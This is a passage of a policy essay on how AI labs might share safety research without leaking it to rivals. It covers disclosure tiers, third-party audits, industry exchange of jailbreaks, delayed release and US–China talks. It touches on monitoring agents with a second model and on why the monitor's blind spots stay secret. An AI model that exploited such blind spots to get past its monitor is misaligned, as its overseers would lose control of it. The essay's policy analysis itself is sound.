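The lab should publish the training method rather than withhold it if the chance that the rival lacks it falls below 25%. The case for publishing the lie detector holds under a wider range of assumptions. The lab should withhold it only if the rival could do more than 52 points of harm with it, or if publishing it would prevent fewer than about 11 points of accidents at other labs.

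The chance that the rival lacks a result is the hardest number to estimate, because a successful theft leaves little public evidence. A lab's case for withholding results also gets weaker as its security gets worse, because a state that can already read the lab's files loses nothing when the lab refuses to publish. Aschenbrenner would reply that the lab should fix its security first.

A rival that adopts a safety method may also have fewer accidents. If the lie detector helped a Chinese lab avoid accidents that would have done 25 points of harm to the rest of the world, that would outweigh the 20 points of harm from the lab's gain, and publishing would do no net harm.

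The better choice also changes over time. Suppose nobody else has the training method at first, so that publishing loses 60 points and saves 30. If the rival and the other labs then find it at the rates in Commey's main example, the loss shrinks faster than the saving, and publishing becomes the better choice after about 2.8 years. By then, however, most of the other labs have found the method themselves, so a lab that waited to publish would save only about 4 of the original 30 points.

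The calculation also assumes that the lab cares about everyone's accidents, but a company bears only part of the harm it causes or prevents. Suppose it counts a fifth of the added risk from China and a fifth of the benefit from the lie detector, but also expects to lose the equivalent of 5 points in sales if competitors can use the lie detector. The company would then lose 6.6 points by publishing and gain 4.2, so it would withhold the result, even though publishing would have left the world 13 points better off. It could truthfully say that China might benefit from the paper, but that risk accounts for only 1.6 of the 6.6 points, and the company would have published if it hadn't expected to lose sales.

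## How can safety work be shared without giving secrets away?

A lab can publish the part of a finding that outsiders need to judge a safety claim, then show the rest to auditors, exchange it privately with other labs, or wait a few months before publishing it. Each option keeps some information from foreign spies, but also from researchers who might have found a mistake.

### Publishing the evidence without the recipe

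Drug companies publish their trial protocols and data on side effects, but not how they make the drug. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants AI labs to divide their safety research similarly. A lab would publish the evidence for a safety claim and could restrict details that would help someone misuse a model or build a stronger one. Navaie's "disclosure ladder" has four levels.

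*Constitutional AI*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, is a useful test of the idea. Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles, then trained it further on an AI's judgements, rather than people's, of which answers were less harmful. The model became less harmful, but a rival could also use the method to save money on human labelling. Anthropic described the method openly, so the last column shows how a more secretive lab might have divided the same work.

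| Level | What the lab releases | Example: *Constitutional AI* |
|---|---|---|
| 0: public | Code, data where the law allows, tests, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties | The principles, an outline of the method, the tests and the scores |
| 1: public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, weights or details of attacks, and the reason for the cuts | The requests that testers used to provoke harmful answers, except those that still work |
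| 2: controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who agree to protect it | The model's weights and exact training settings, for a team that will repeat the experiment |
| 3: delayed release | A notice that the material exists and why the lab is holding it back, then the material itself once the risk has fallen | The training settings, once other labs have methods that are just as good |

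The ladder works well for the weights and the dangerous requests, because readers can judge the main result without them. It works less well for the method, because the evidence for a training technique is hard to separate from the technique itself. A strong Chinese lab could probably rebuild the method from the public outline, but if Anthropic had cut the outline, readers would have had scores and no idea what produced them.

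Navaie also proposes that a committee decide what to restrict. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and usually an outside expert. The members would write down who could misuse the material, how they could do it, how much harm it could cause, whether the lab could reduce the danger in some other way, which level applies, and when to reconsider. They would also sign a public record of the restriction. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and at least half of the committee hearing the challenge would be new members.

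This procedure could help outsiders work out a lab's motives. Navaie accepts trade secrets as a legitimate reason to restrict material, but the committee's form covers only misuse. A lab worried only about its sales would have to describe a threat it didn't believe in, and named people would have to sign the description.

Navaie admits that the scheme is untested and that a lab adopting it alone would take on burdens its competitors avoided, so conferences, funders or regulators might have to require it. A pilot study found no independent check of the main claim in any of ten alignment papers, which suggests that the scheme is needed, but only one person assessed those papers. Navaie also scored eight influential papers and concluded that independent verification was close to absent in every group, although the scores include partial credit in three of the four groups.

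### Evidence that only an auditor sees

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts examine a lab's confidential information, check its claims about safety and security, and publish their conclusions. Investors trust a company's accounts partly for a similar reason, because an outside accountant has seen records that they can't. The public might get a summary or a redacted report, while the lab's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full text.

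Auditors could read the most sensitive documents at the lab's offices or on laptops that the lab monitors. The lab could also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. Auditors could test the model in a secure computing environment where they can't copy it and the lab can't see their queries. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

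Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which are separate from RAND's security levels.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its chain of thought and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and basic failures of safeguards | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
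| 2 | Months | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, past incidents, and staff from several departments | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of test results | Sophisticated fraud, and faults in places they didn't sample |
| 3 | Several years | Every model from the inside, the training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment |
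| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and tests of the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

They estimate, very loosely, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought only level 1 was already achievable, and counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first examples. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed that autumn was closer to level 2 in its length and use of interviews, though METR didn't have access to the unreleased models.

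If only the auditor has seen the evidence, readers can't check the auditor's reasoning and have to decide how far to trust it. The audit's assurance level helps them decide. Auditors at the first two levels are unlikely to notice intentional deception, so a favourable report at those levels is worth little to someone who thinks the company might lie. Readers also need to know who paid for the audit, whether the company can choose a different auditor next time, and what the auditor couldn't see or publish. METR's statements about redactions give some of this information.

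Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would discourage unjustified secrecy, because a company could no longer withhold a document and still hope for a favourable report.

Even an honest and thorough audit can examine the wrong model. A lab's public model may be well controlled while a more dangerous one runs inside the company. An audit of OpenAI's products, for example, could have missed the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Findings also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, because labs keep changing their models and the software around them.

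Better audits also make auditors a more valuable target for spies. An auditor at level 3 would know about a lab's training data, safeguards and internal disagreements, and might know the same about several competitors. METR's troubles in 2026 show that an auditor can make ordinary security mistakes. Keeping the most sensitive material at the lab reduces this risk, but a foreign intelligence service can still bribe or threaten the people who have read it.

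Level 4 would require several independent audit teams. This would expose the evidence to more people, but readers could learn much more from the audits. If two teams saw the same hidden data and disagreed, the public would know that the conclusion was uncertain without seeing the data.

### Exchange among the labs

The labs' main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which they agreed in March 2025 to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its members signed, and their lawyers helped decide what the agreement would cover. The six members that Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, listed for Congress in June are all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

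The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes how companies tell each other about weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks or ways of corrupting training data. They also share reports of attempts to break into or manipulate their models, and of model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons.

Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to share information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. "Protocols" could mean safeguards or administrative procedures, so it is unclear how much alignment research they share. The marketing article *Frontier Model Forum* relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese distillation. Even competitors have reason to share these methods,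 because a distiller banned by one lab can move to another.

The full agreement is not public. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The announcement calls the sharing voluntary, so a company may be free to keep an embarrassing weakness to itself.

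The same contributor suggested that the Forum could also circulate safety research that labs don't want to publish. A company's lawyers and press officers might approve this more readily than publication, because a paper about a frightening fault would not reach journalists. This would help protect the lab's reputation and, to some extent, guard against espionage. It wouldn't help a lab that is keeping a method from its American competitors, because they would receive the research.

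Labs can also warn the government privately. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might brief an agency about a new ability or the early results of an attack on its own model, and argues for clearer protections for companies that share this information. Without such protections, a company may worry that its warning will be used as evidence against it.

The Forum's exchange leaves out university researchers, who could test whether the fixes work, and Chinese labs. Excluding Chinese labs helps keep the American companies' weak points hidden, but if a jailbreak works on both Claude and DeepSeek's models, Anthropic can repair Claude while American businesses go on using a vulnerable Chinese model. The members could tell DeepSeek about the jailbreak after fixing their own models, when it would be much less useful for attacking those models.

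A spy who got into the exchange would find working attacks on several companies' models in one place. One careless member could expose the others' secrets, and outsiders can't check how carefully each member handles what it receives.

### Publishing later

DeepMind reportedly holds back some papers for six months. When a paper describes a security flaw, the lab can wait to publish until the affected companies have fixed it. With a training method, there is no fix to wait for, so the lab has to guess how long a rival would take to discover it independently.

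Suppose a safety technique also cuts the computing power a lab needs by a fifth. If better methods halve that requirement every eight months, as in the estimate RAND cited, the saving equals about two and a half months of ordinary progress. Hiding the technique for six months would keep a rival at most that much further behind during those six months, and less if the rival finds part of the technique itself.

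A six-month delay also leaves other labs without the technique. If three of them each release two models in that time, six models reach the public without it. Researchers may lose even more when a finding concerns one model. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 about three months after Mythos 5, so a study of Mythos 5 delayed by six months would have described an outdated model, and an outside team might have struggled to repeat the study.

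A six-month delay is easier to defend for a new way of detecting deception than for the results of testing a single model, because a general method loses value more slowly.

Under level 3 of Navaie's ladder, a lab would announce immediately that it was holding something back and why. Outsiders could then object, and the lab would find it harder to forget about the paper. But rivals would also learn that there is something to find, as they did from the warnings about encryption. The lab could describe the subject broadly and still commit to a date for reconsidering the decision. Without a date, a temporary delay can easily become permanent, because the researchers move on to other projects and nobody wants to write up old results.

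### A lock that rivals could share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, the nuclear locks that Bucknall and colleagues cite as a precedent. These locks stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, which protects against an officer acting without orders or a thief.

The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, and a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate. The United States had a strong reason to want Soviet locks to work, because a single unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. It could explain the principle without revealing its own codes or how a particular American weapon was wired. Soviet engineers could then build the locks themselves, without having to trust a device made by their enemy.

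A lab can require two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights, which makes theft harder without making the model more capable. An American lab could explain how it does this without revealing its passwords. If Chinese labs adopted the rule, their models would be harder for terrorists to steal, but also for American spies, so US officials might have mixed feelings about sharing it.

A lab can also tell other labs that it monitors its agents with a second model, which reads their reasoning and stops dangerous actions. It should keep secret the list of actions that the second model misses, because an attacker could use that list to get around the monitoring.

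Training methods are less like a lock on a missile, which adds safety without increasing the missile's range. RLHF made models safer but also much more useful. Making a safety method work on a particular model may also require detailed knowledge of that model. In that case, a lab's engineers can't help a rival without learning about the rival's model or revealing something about their own.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

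The American and Chinese governments have begun talking about AI safety, starting with subjects that reveal little about how to build a model. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that at their Beijing summit in May 2026, they discussed a protocol for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other "non-state bad actors". The nuclear locks had a similar purpose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said it was "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead.

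In September the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical, except that the White House wrote of "Super Intelligence" and Beijing of AI.

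On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to compare how they review advanced models before release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Ten days later, after a summit in Shenzhen, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But at the same summit, Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

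These announcements cover warnings, procedures and a general principle, and none mentions sharing alignment techniques. They resemble the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues considered the safest area for cooperation. Comparing how the two governments test models could reveal more, but each side can describe when it tests and who decides without sharing its test questions about weapons.

The incident channel also depends on labs reporting incidents, because neither government can pass on one it hasn't heard about. California's law didn't require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

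Safety talks may also help each side gather intelligence on the other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can expect to learn the same about America. Both sides therefore have a reason to attend but also to withhold anything sensitive.

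China may also restrict what its researchers can share. EconoTimes reported that two Chinese ministries had proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export controls. The ministries said they wanted to prevent AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, and would still allow normal international exchanges. American labs have already found that normal exchanges can be hard to separate from controlled ones.

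### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who sees the material | What a spy could gain | What independent researchers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure ladder | Everyone sees the evidence, and vetted outsiders see more | An outline of the method, which a strong lab may be able to complete | The tests and the reasons for any cuts, and the full experiment if they get access |
| Outside audit | Auditors, the company's leaders and perhaps a regulator | Little from the public summary, but a great deal from the auditors' files | Who did the audit and what it covered, but little of the evidence |
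| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | Working attacks on several companies' models | Almost nothing, unless a member publishes it |
| Delayed publication | The lab first, then everyone | Whatever it can steal before the release date | Everything the lab eventually publishes, though perhaps about an old model |
| US–China talks | Officials, and perhaps invited experts | News of the other side's failures, and hints about its tests | Only what the governments announce |

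A lab can combine these arrangements. If a training method makes models both more honest and much better at programming, the lab could have an outside team repeat the experiment at the lab's offices. The lab could publish whether the team succeeded and commit to a date for deciding whether to release the details.
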